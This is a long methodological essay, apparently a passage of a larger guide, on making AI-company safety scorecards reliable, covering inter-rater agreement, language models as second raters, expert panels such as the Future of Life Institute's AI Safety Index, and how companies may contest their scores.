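**An unclear rule** is the cause if both have read the same paragraph but understand the criterion differently. Perhaps Anna counts a test run after an early release to some customers, and Ben doesn't, because the rubric says only "before release". They should choose a meaning, write it down, and re-score every company on that criterion, because otherwise Northgate would be the only one scored under the new rule.

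Anna and Ben have a **difference of view** when they agree on the evidence and on what the rule means but still score differently. Anna thinks nine days of testing is a serious effort for a model like Northgate's, and Ben thinks it is far too short. More discussion may produce a single score, but mainly because one of them gets tired of arguing. It is more honest to publish both scores and use the average in the total. A third person can break a tie when the scorecard needs a yes or no, but for questions like this it is better to average over more raters.

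In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues attributed their disagreements mainly to the first two causes: one researcher had overlooked something, or the two had interpreted an indicator slightly differently. They settled all 148 by discussion. Differences in interpretation may have mattered more than missed evidence. In 2024 the companies submitted reports that addressed each indicator directly, so both raters had the relevant text in front of them. If missed evidence had caused most of the disagreements, the agreement rate should have risen noticeably, but it went from 85.2% to 85.3%.

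Agreement rose to 89.4% in 2025, after the team rewrote most of the indicators and made several stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by loosely describing what its model can do, and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. This suggests that unclear rules had caused many of the earlier disagreements. The companies and the evidence also changed between editions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

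A scorecard should publish both raters' original scores, the final scores, and the cause of each disagreement. If 20 of 25 disagreements came from unclear rules, for example, the rater knows to fix the rubric before recruiting anyone else. The scorecard should also report the agreement rate, kappa (weighted if the scale is graded), the average gap between the raters' scores for each company, and who the raters are and how they know each other.

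### Reviewing scores instead of repeating them

SaferAI used more people than the transparency index did, but they did not score independently. A single researcher first scored each area, then two others reviewed all 780 scores, checking that the reasons were sound and that similar evidence received similar scores at different companies. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal".

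Reading twelve companies' scores on the same criterion side by side helps a reviewer catch mistakes, such as Meta getting 50% for a sentence that earned Microsoft 25%. Reviewing is also quicker than scoring from scratch, because the quotations and reasons are already there.

But a review can't measure reliability, because nobody produces a second score without knowing the first. Even if the reviewers had counted their objections, they would have learned only how often they found a score hard to accept, not how often they would have chosen a different one. By the time the team finished, it had also removed most of the disagreements that an outsider would want to know about.

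The first score can also act as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later judgements towards it. Suppose Ben would have given Northgate 40 on his own, but he first sees Anna's 65, with a quotation and a sensible reason. He then asks whether 65 is defensible, which is a much easier test to pass. He may accept it, or suggest 55. The published record then shows a gap of 10 points or none, when their independent scores would have differed by 25.

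SaferAI's scale probably makes this more likely, because its middle steps are hard to tell apart. A reviewer has little reason to change a score of 50% just because 25% would also have been reasonable. The reviewer is also likely to rely on the passages the first researcher quoted, and so may miss the same things.

A team can get most of both benefits with a modest amount of extra work. A reviewer could score a random 78 of the 780 pairs from the original frameworks before opening the first researcher's scores. The team would calculate agreement from those 78 and then review everything in the usual way.

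### Language models as second raters

A rater who can't find another person could use a language model as the second rater, since it is cheap and always available. Whether this works depends mostly on the type of criterion.

Caban's study resembles the situation of a lone rater. Working alone, Caban had classified 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, recording which agreement statistic each paper reported and whether that statistic suited the study. Three models, made by NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba, then classified the same papers from their full text, without seeing Caban's answers. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two raters.

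| Question about each paper | All four raters | Each model compared with Caban |
|---|---|---|
| Which agreement statistic does it report? | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Does that statistic suit the study? | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.73 |

The models did well when the answer was printed in the paper but much worse when they had to judge whether a choice was appropriate. Caban had concluded that 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic, or none at all. That share ranged from 61% to 84% depending on the rater.

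The models had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and a search could not find 8–10% of those quotations in the paper. Anyone who uses a model to score companies should therefore search the source for every quotation, which a simple script can do. Each model gave the same answer on 95–100% of repeated runs of the first question, so running one model five times would have made its answers look almost perfectly reliable, even though the models disagreed with each other. Repeated runs measure a model's occasion noise, as re-scoring does for a person, but they don't add a second rater.

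Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They compared five ways of using models to grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Giving the model one plain rubric worked best. In several cases, models graded this way as well as or better than people without expert knowledge, at less than a thousandth of the cost, although that comparison used only a small pilot group. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria made the models less accurate. This is a slight problem for a scorecard, where small criteria help people agree and show companies what to fix. Dev and colleagues recommend checking a model's grades against experts' grades before relying on them. A rater could do this with about twenty scores on which two people already agree.

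Models may be more useful for finding evidence than for scoring it. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and compared its findings with their own team's for the six companies that had not submitted reports. For the average company, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information the team had found on 8. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the information is scattered over many pages. It did worse on training data and computing power, which usually require a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to decide which findings counted.

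The hardest criteria on a safety scorecard involve judging whether a plan is any good, and models seem to be weakest here. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models could predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Since guessing would get 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.2 and 0.54. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but even 70% would fall short of the human estimate.

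The human agreement figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that researchers felt strongly confident about. Two people who had never spoken would probably agree less often, especially on close calls. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's estimate, and that the model used little text to reason and could not search the web. Both might have done better with more time, and scoring a safety framework certainly requires more than ten minutes.

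**Models may also share errors.** If Anna uses Claude to summarise Northgate's documents and then asks Claude for a second score, her score and Claude's may agree because both rest on the same mistaken summary. The model giving the second score should come from a different developer and read the original documents. Its training data may still include ratings from AI Lab Watch or SaferAI, in which case its score could partly repeat theirs.

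Using several models may not solve this. Caban warns that models from one family agree with each other more than they should, and recommends using models from at least two makers. Caban cites a study in which a group of three models had a kappa of 0.43 with human judgements, lower than the 0.57 of a single model. Two people reached 0.84 with each other. Shared errors could explain why the group did no better than the single model, but so could weak models in the group.

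A model might also favour the company that made it. Caban, like Dev and colleagues, cites research showing that models tend to prefer their own output, and considers the effect large enough to distort rankings of AI agents. That research covers text the models wrote, so it doesn't apply to a company's safety policy unless the company used its own model to draft it. Wan and colleagues' Claude-based agent found more than the human team did for Anthropic, but it also did so for four of the other five companies, so this isn't a sign of favouritism.

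Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models score their makers' safety practices more generously, but a rater could run a small one. Claude, GPT and a model from a company outside the scorecard would each score Anthropic and OpenAI on the same thirty criteria, first with the companies' names removed and then with them restored. If restoring the names raised Claude's scores for Anthropic more than it raised the other models' scores for Anthropic, the rater should not use Claude to score Anthropic.

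## Convening a panel of outside experts

When two raters agree on the evidence but still disagree about the score, a larger panel keeps either one's opinion from deciding the result. The Future of Life Institute uses a panel for its AI Safety Index, and seven volunteer experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition.

### From evidence to grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators and sorted it into six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Their 85 pages of grading sheets explain what each indicator covers and why it matters, and list what the staff found about each company. The sheets also summarise Chinese AI regulation and match some indicators to the EU's code of practice and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute offered this material as background, not as a rubric, and encouraged the reviewers to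 use their own judgement.

The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and could add short justifications and recommendations. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. Not every reviewer graded every domain, because the institute assigned domains by expertise.

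The institute then turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's total.

| Company | Total | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
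| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 since the previous edition, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, each total is an average of 42 grades. In that case, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one reviewer graded it about one letter higher in one domain. The institute still calls the 2.28 a C+ in its results chapter.

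### Choices that stay with the organiser

The panel took over the grading, but the institute still chose the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. It also weighted all six domains equally, whether or not the reviewers agreed. As a result, the four indicators for existential safety together count as much toward the total as the ten for information sharing.

Changing reviewers can affect comparisons over time. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers for its Winter 2025 edition. Two left and one joined for the next panel. If the two who left had graded everything one letter higher than the other six, their departure alone would have lowered every company's score by a quarter of a point.

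Scores don't seem to have shifted that uniformly. The top three companies' scores fell by less than 0.1, but xAI lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55, while Meta gained 0.22. Some of this could come from individual reviewers' opinions of those companies, or from the two indicators the institute added on safety incidents and military use. The institute could separate out the effect of reviewers' opinions by also publishing the change in the average grade from the six people who served both times.

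Keeping individual grades confidential can make it easier for reviewers to give low ones. A professor whose students want jobs at OpenAI, or who needs a company's help to study its models, may hesitate to give an F publicly. But confidentiality also prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed. An average of C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+, or that half gave an A- and half gave a D.

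Readers also can't tell how many reviewers share an opinion. In its detailed findings on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute says one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The executive summary attributes the same words to "reviewers", and Axios reported them as the panel's view. The other reviewers may well have agreed, but the published material doesn't show whether they did.

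The institute could fix much of this without naming the reviewers. For each domain, it could publish the number of reviewers, how far apart their grades typically were, and a measure of agreement. It should probably not publish each company's lowest grade, because a company that knew only two or three people had graded a domain might guess who gave that grade.

### How much averaging helps

A panel dilutes one person's bias. If six unbiased people joined Anna, the 25 extra points she gives Northgate would raise its average score by only about 3.6 points (25 / 7).

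The same arithmetic applies to the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer would have to raise DeepMind's grades by 0.27 × 7, or about 1.9 points, in every domain to close the gap. The institute's staff would probably notice a change of nearly two full letters. A reviewer who also marked OpenAI down would need to move each company's grades by only about one letter, which is easier to miss. With three reviewers per domain, raising DeepMind by 0.8 points would be enough. Z.ai and Alibaba are so close that one reviewer could reverse their order by changing a single grade by about half a letter.

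Averaging also reduces noise. A common way to measure this uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things people are rating. If one rater's scores have a reliability of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. To see where it comes from, let V be the variance from real differences and E the variance from one rater's errors, so that ρ = V / (V + E). Averaging k independent raters leaves V unchanged and divides E by k, so the reliability becomes V / (V + E/k), which is the same formula rewritten.

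In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes specialists in the UK rated 288 answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. A chatbot had written half of the answers and the specialists had written the other half. Three specialists rated each answer on six qualities, without knowing who had written it. For overall quality, the reliability was 0.27 for one rater's scores and 0.53 for the average of three.

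The formula gives exactly this increase, but the match isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the statistic that Guo and colleagues report for three raters is the same formula written differently. The last two columns of this table extend their results to larger panels using the formula.

| What the specialists judged | One rater | Three raters | Seven raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
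|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 42 |
| Overall quality | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 9 |

The first few extra raters help most. For overall quality, going from one rater to three adds 0.26, from three to seven adds 0.19, and from seven to eleven adds 0.08.

Doctors agreed less about clinical accuracy than about empathy, probably because most of the answers were accurate. The typical score was 4 out of 5 for both the chatbot's and the doctors' answers, which left few real differences for the raters to find. Reliability falls when the things being rated differ less. When Guo and colleagues looked only at the doctors' answers, one rater's reliability for overall quality fell from 0.27 to 0.05.

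This matters for a ranking of companies. The institute's totals run from 0.33 to 2.66, so its panel could be very reliable across all nine companies and still be poor at ordering the top three. The standard deviation of the nine totals is 0.85. Even if their reliability were 0.9, which most people would call excellent, the typical error in one company's total would be

0.85 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.27 points

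That is as large as the whole gap between OpenAI and DeepMind.

Nobody outside the institute can work out the real figure, because the institute's account of its methods and results includes no measure of agreement between reviewers and doesn't give the number of reviewers for each domain. The seven-person figure of 0.72 for diabetes specialists is only an illustration, since grading AI companies could be easier or harder than the specialists' task.

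The formula also depends on the raters being about equally reliable, judging the same companies, and making independent errors. A real panel only partly meets these conditions. Reliability matters because adding a careless rater can make the average worse.

### A severe reviewer in one domain

Suppose Anna and Ben grade three companies on governance and security. Carla grades only security, and she gives each company a grade two letters lower than they do, where the scale allows it.

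| Company | Governance grades | Average | Security grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | B, B | 3.00 | B, B, D | 2.33 |
| Eastmoor | C, C | 2.00 | C, C, F | 1.33 |
| Westlake | D, D | 1.00 | D, D, F | 0.67 |

Carla lowers the security score of every company. The ranking stays the same, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the industry is worse at security than at governance. She also shrinks the gap between Eastmoor and Westlake from 1 point to 0.67, because she can't mark Westlake lower than an F.

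A severe reviewer is unlikely to explain the institute's claim that existential safety is the weakest domain, because the difference is too large. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety and at least a C+ in every other domain. If only three people graded existential safety, one of them would have had to mark Anthropic about three letters lower than the others to create a gap of one letter. Smaller differences, such as DeepMind's C for safety frameworks and C- for governance, could more easily depend on who graded which domain.

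### Shared outlook and shared evidence

People with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes, and these don't cancel out. Suppose that each of seven reviewers has a typical error of 0.8 grade points. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 0.8 / √7, or 0.30. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.3, it is

0.8 × √((1 + 6 × 0.3) / 7) = 0.51

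The seven reviewers are then worth only 2.5 independent ones. Adding more people of the same kind would never raise that number above 3.3.

Axios pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its panellists share significant concerns about advanced AI. The panel does vary in other ways, with specialists in both machine learning and governance and one member based in Beijing. But someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably grade existential safety very differently, and the panel's average might not include such a grade.

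Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. Like the complaint about AI Lab Watch's criteria, this is partly fair, at least for the indicator on whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Meta also releases open models, and it scored a C- in that domain partly because it had published a framework. Adding reviewers couldn't settle how far the criteria are unfair to open models, because all the reviewers would be using the same criteria.

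The reviewers also work from the same grading sheets. If the staff miss a document about Alibaba's testing, all seven reviewers may miss it too, and their agreement would make the mistaken score look more reliable. The Future of Life Institute tried to limit such problems by searching the same way for every company. It acknowledges that it has to assume the companies' official reports are true, so a false statement by a company could mislead the whole panel.

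A cheap test would be to ask every reviewer, before grading, to list any important document they know of that isn't in the sheets.

### When experts disagree on principle

Some disagreements come from different views of what good work looks like. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising together, then rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and how much harm it could do.

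The raters still disagreed a great deal. The reliability of a single rater's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor. It was lowest for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist averaged 3.8 on this factor and another averaged 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the other had given a 4.

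In interviews, the psychiatrists explained the difference. The stricter one gave high marks only if the response included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 would reflect neither view. Jafari and colleagues consider both views reasonable and doubt that further discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up their clinical philosophy.

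They are probably right that the two psychiatrists would never agree on a single score, but a better rubric could have narrowed the dispute. One yes-or-no item could cover whether the response says it comes from an AI, and another whether it suggests professional help. Both psychiatrists would probably answer these the same way. They would still disagree about how much each item should count, but readers could see that disagreement and choose a side.

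This wouldn't work for everything. The psychiatrists also differed by more than a point on empathy, and one thought that a safe but cold response could make a person close the chat and never ask for help again. A checklist can't easily measure that. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to attention problems, so the most important criteria may be the hardest to agree on. The study had only three raters, and each rated a response once, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise, but that can't explain a pattern as regular as the one for boundaries.

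The institute's panel has similar disputes. One of its reviewers argued that interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is inadequate as the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Someone who thinks companies must detect a problem before they can prevent it could give Anthropic a much better grade for the same research. If four reviewers gave a B and three gave an F, publishing those grades would tell readers more than publishing the average, a C- that nobody chose.

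### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of using experts to grade safety frameworks. The simplest is a survey in which independent experts grade each criterion, explain their grades and note what they are unsure about. The organiser then publishes the average grade and, ideally, the spread. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants but accept that too few experts may have the time. The institute's index resembles a small survey, but it covers more than safety frameworks and the institute's staff supply the evidence.

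A Delphi study adds discussion. After the first round of grades, each expert sees the group's results and an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons. They discuss these in a workshop and can then change their grades. They can repeat this until they agree, but they don't have to. This works well for correcting mistakes caused by misread rules or missed documents.

Workshops are hard to schedule, and Alaga and colleagues warn that people may move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. As with two raters, the organiser should measure the experts' agreement before they discuss the grades. If seven experts started with grades from A to F and ended with seven Cs, readers should see both sets of grades.

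In an audit, a small group of experts gets access to confidential documents, interviews staff, and may watch safety tests at the company's offices. Only an audit could show whether a company with a thin public record has good internal practices. But it takes the most time and depends on the company's cooperation. Alaga and colleagues suggest that companies might commission the audits themselves, but this would make the audits less independent. The Future of Life Institute already considers some outside tests of models less independent because the developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered to pay for them.

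None of these methods corrects for a severe reviewer like Carla, but a statistical model can. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, uses one because most of its experts know only one or a few countries, so a severe expert could make a country look less democratic than it is. The model assumes that each expert has their own cutoffs between grades, and estimates these together with the countries' scores. To make ratings comparable across experts, V-Dem asks some of them to rate extra countries or the same short descriptions of invented countries.

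The AI Safety Index has too few grades for the full version of the model. Nine companies, six domains and seven reviewers give at most 378 grades. A scale of thirteen letter grades has twelve cutoffs per reviewer, so the model would need to estimate 84. It would be more realistic to estimate one severity figure per reviewer. If every reviewer graded the same domain and Carla averaged one letter lower than the others there, the institute could add one letter to her grades in the other domains.

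This correction assumes that Carla is equally harsh in every domain. It also can't show whether she is too harsh or the others are too generous, so it helps with comparing domains but not with judging the industry as a whole.

### A small panel for a lone rater

A lone rater can't easily recruit seven professors, but two or three reviewers for the most contested criteria may be enough to catch a serious error. On AI Lab Watch, risk assessment would have been the best category to send to reviewers because it had the highest effective weight.

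The workload is manageable. Three criteria and seven companies make 21 scores per reviewer. If the rater has already collected the relevant quotations and each score takes ten minutes, each reviewer needs three and a half hours. People who run other scorecards might do it in exchange for the same help with theirs. With the rater's own score included, each company would have three or four scores on each criterion. If one person's reliability were 0.27, as it was for the diabetes specialists, the average of three scores would have a reliability of 0.53, and the average of four would have a reliability of 0.60.

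As with a second rater, the best panelists are people likely to disagree, such as a security engineer, someone who works on AI policy and someone who thinks the catastrophic risks are small. They should receive the evidence but not the rater's scores.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their general approach before they start rating. For a scorecard, each reviewer could write two sentences on what a company would have to do to earn full marks on a criterion. If one reviewer wants independent testing of every model and another mainly wants a promise to stop at a danger threshold, the rater learns before scoring begins that the criterion combines two things, and can split it.

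The rater can then settle disagreements the same way as with a second rater. If OpenAI gets 20%, 25% and 70% for risk assessment, and nobody missed a document or misread the rule, the scorecard should show all three scores with the reasons for them and leave OpenAI and DeepMind tied for second place.

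## Letting companies contest their scores

Seven outside reviewers may all miss a document that a company employee could find quickly. The simplest way to catch such a mistake is to show each company its draft scores before publishing them. Companies will also argue for better scores, so the rater needs rules about which arguments it will accept.

### How the transparency index handles rebuttals

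In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues sent leaders at each of ten companies that company's 100 draft scores, with a source and written justification for each score. The two raters had already settled their disagreements. The companies had two business weeks to reply and could cite only information public by 15 September. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence private.

All ten companies replied. Eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. That makes 70 objections and ten points in total, so the researchers accepted roughly one objection in seven. They published only averages, so more scores could have changed if some fell. The objections often showed that a company had misunderstood an indicator or the reason for a score, and the researchers clarified the wording.

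Even ten points spread across eight companies can affect a ranking. OpenAI and Stability AI, which both contested scores, finished only one point apart, so a single accepted objection could have decided their order.

The later editions gave companies more room to negotiate:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the first evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for six others |
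| Time to contest scores | Two business weeks | Several weeks of emails and video meetings | One week for a first reply, then long exchanges |
| New disclosures | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reported effect | 8.75 scores contested, 1.25 points gained | No separate figure for this stage | 18.9 indicators updated, 9.71 points gained |

In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all thirteen companies, including those that had not written a report. The average gain of 9.71 points after the replies can't be for all thirteen, because thirteen whole-number changes can't average 9.71. It does fit seven, which is the number of companies that wrote their own reports. If the other six gained nothing, the average for all thirteen before the replies was about 35, not the 31 you get by subtracting 9.71 from the final average. The kappa for that edition would be about 0.77 instead of 0.75.

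### Corrected errors and new disclosures

A score can rise during a rebuttal because the rater overlooked or misread public evidence, or because the company published something new. In 2023 the researchers refused anything published after the cut-off date, so that year's figures reflect almost entirely the rater's mistakes. Those mistakes seem to have lowered the scores of the companies that objected by only about one point in 100.

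New disclosures had a much larger effect in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues found that they added an average of 14.2 points over the whole process, which included the reports companies wrote before seeing any scores. Without them, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its flagship model during the process, and about half of its points came from new information. OpenAI's only new disclosure was why it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text.

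The 2025 figures mix the two causes. Companies "clarified, corrected, or otherwise updated" their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and Wan and colleagues don't say how many of these changes fixed a rater's mistake. If mistakes lowered scores about as much as in 2023, more than eight of the 9.71 points came from new or clearer information. This is a rough guess, because the indicators and companies had changed. A few score changes also came from the researchers applying their standards more consistently across companies.

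For a transparency index, a new disclosure is a real improvement, whatever prompted it. The 2025 process led some companies to reveal how they protect their models from theft, and 8 of the 13 now describe their measures. Earlier research found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

On a safety scorecard, a new disclosure is harder to interpret. Northgate might reveal a testing programme that it has run for two years, or it might write a new policy the day before the deadline because it saw from the draft which sentence would earn a point. Both would raise its score by the same amount, but only the testing programme would show that Northgate was already safer than its draft score suggested.

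### A survey is not a rebuttal

The Future of Life Institute contacts companies earlier in the process. Its 2026 survey had 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing and others on outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. Two were about whether each outside tester had financial or other ties to the company. The institute highlighted the companies' answers in the reviewers' grading sheets and published the answers in full.

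A survey can fill gaps in the public record, but it can't show that a reviewer has misread the answers. The institute's description of its method doesn't mention letting companies see draft grades. A company that answered every question could still get a D because a reviewer confused two of its policies, and it wouldn't see the grade until publication.

The institute could reduce this risk without exposing its reviewers to lobbying. Before grading begins, it could send each company its own section of the grading sheets and ask for factual corrections. The companies would see the evidence but have no grades to bargain over. This would catch missing or outdated documents, though not a reviewer's misreading.

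Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, compared with five of eight for the previous edition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, took the previous edition's response rate as a sign that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. Four of the five American companies answered for that edition, all except Meta. In 2026 Meta answered but xAI did not, so the number of American companies that answered stayed at four.

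### What companies say in reply

Mistral's public complaint that the institute's criteria penalise open models is useful because outsiders can check it against the published indicators. The private correspondence of 2023 is less useful to readers, who can't see OpenAI's or Meta's objections or why the researchers rejected most of them.

The published reports for the 2025 transparency index show more of the companies' reasoning. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 and sometimes gave a specific reason. For example, it argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". These replies earned no points, but they help readers tell whether a company chose to keep something secret or forgot to answer.

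Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 are missing from the index. The researchers name nine of them. Seven declined, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and two, Zhipu AI and Stability AI, never answered. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

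### Why companies that take part score higher

Companies that engaged more with the 2025 transparency index scored much higher:

| How the company took part | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote its own report | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer | 54 |
| Only replied to its draft scores | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 39 |
| Neither | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 18 |

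One reason to let companies contest their scores is that they know things researchers can't find. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. One of these indicators is whether a company discloses an organisation chart of the teams behind the model, which few companies would otherwise publish.

Companies that take part may also have been more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that writing a report shouldn't affect much, because they depend on things a company has to make public anyway, such as its terms of use or downloadable model weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5, which suggests that the two groups already differed. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which is consistent with the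 reports also raising total scores.

The researchers could also have become more generous to people they met every week. The figures can't rule this out, but most of the gap must have a different cause. Before they contested anything, the seven companies that wrote reports averaged about 44, well above the final average of 25 for the other six. Cooperation didn't guarantee a good score either. Meta and OpenAI wrote reports and got 31 and 35, while Anthropic got 46 without writing one. An outsider could test directly for such generosity by re-scoring a sample of the evidence without knowing which companies had attended meetings.

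The pattern is even clearer in the Future of Life Institute's index, where the five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If every indicator counted equally, getting an A+ instead of an F on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's total (4.3 / 60). That is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba, which didn't. But it is far too little to explain the 1.25-point gap between the average scores of companies that answered and those that didn't.

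The survey can also raise scores indirectly, as it did for Google's whistleblowing policy. Meta's total rose in the edition for which it started answering, and xAI's fell when it stopped. We would expect both changes if answering raises scores, but Meta also published a more detailed safety framework. Answering a survey can reasonably count as information sharing, but it is very weak evidence of whether a company's models are safe. A safety scorecard should therefore show who replied in a separate column that earns no points.

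### How contesting can distort the ranking

Companies point out the mistakes that hurt them and have little reason to mention the ones that help. Suppose Northgate and Eastmoor both deserve 40 points out of 100. The rater has wrongly withheld five points from each and given each five points it didn't earn, so both totals are correct by luck. Northgate contests its scores and wins back the five missing points, while Eastmoor doesn't reply. Northgate now has 45 points to Eastmoor's 40, although every change the rater made was justified.

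The rater can limit this by also re-checking a random sample of each company's uncontested points. If one in ten of those turns out to be wrong, the companies that replied probably have inflated totals.

The evidence is mixed on whether large companies gain most from contesting their scores. They have staff who can spend a week on a reply, but in 2024 Bommasani and colleagues found that large companies had trouble getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a disclosure. AI21 Labs, a startup, gained 19 points while contesting its 2025 scores, more than any other company. Willingness seems to matter at least as much as size, although a short deadline could still prevent a small team busy with a release from replying.

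A bigger danger for a lone rater is capture, in which the rated companies gradually gain influence over the ratings, even without threats or bribes. Partly because of conversations with companies, Wan and colleagues narrowed some indicators to cover only the five largest sources of data. They also began to give a point to a company that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that had it. This is fair to a company whose cloud provider won't tell it how much energy it used, but the company can now earn the point without anyone learning the figure.

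The researchers also made other indicators stricter, and the average score fell, so the companies clearly hadn't taken control of the index. But Wan's team had eight members who could check each other's judgement. A lone rater who hears the same reasonable complaint from four policy teams has no colleague to ask whether it is also self-serving.

The workload adds to the pressure. If seven companies each update 19 indicators and each update takes half an hour to check, the rater needs about 66 hours. By the fifth email about the same criterion, awarding the company the point it wants may seem to the rater like the quickest way to finish.

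### A procedure for one person

The rater should send every company its draft scores on the same day, with the rule, the quotation and the source behind each score. It is better to leave out the total and the ranking, because a company that knows it is two points behind a rival will look for ways to gain two points and have less reason to concentrate on real mistakes.

Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for companies to reply, with one reminder after the first week. Any extension should apply to every company. For the 2025 transparency index, companies that asked could get up to two extra weeks to write their reports, which favours the ones that think to ask. If a company doesn't reply, the rater should write "no reply" beside its name and spend an extra hour searching its documents, because nobody else will argue its case.

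Each company may send one written reply to its score, and the rater answers it once in writing. The rater should decline phone calls, or at least ask for every argument in writing afterwards. Evidence counts only if the rater can publish it, since readers can't check a confidential document and rivals can't challenge it. This will sometimes leave a good company with a low score, but a lone rater has no way to audit private claims. A rater with friends at a company should ask someone else to judge that company's objections.

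Companies cannot negotiate the weights. Every company would like its strongest category to count for more, and a rater who agrees to one such request has no good reason to refuse the next. Companies can criticise the weights publicly, and the rater can consider the criticism for the next edition. If an objection exposes an unclear rule, the rater should clarify the rule and re-score all the companies on that criterion.

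The rater then publishes a log of every objection and its result. Northgate scored 2.5 out of 8 on whistleblower protection, and its log might look like this:

| Item | Northgate's reply | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges reports within seven days | Cites a public staff handbook that the rater had missed | 0 to 1 | Rater's error |
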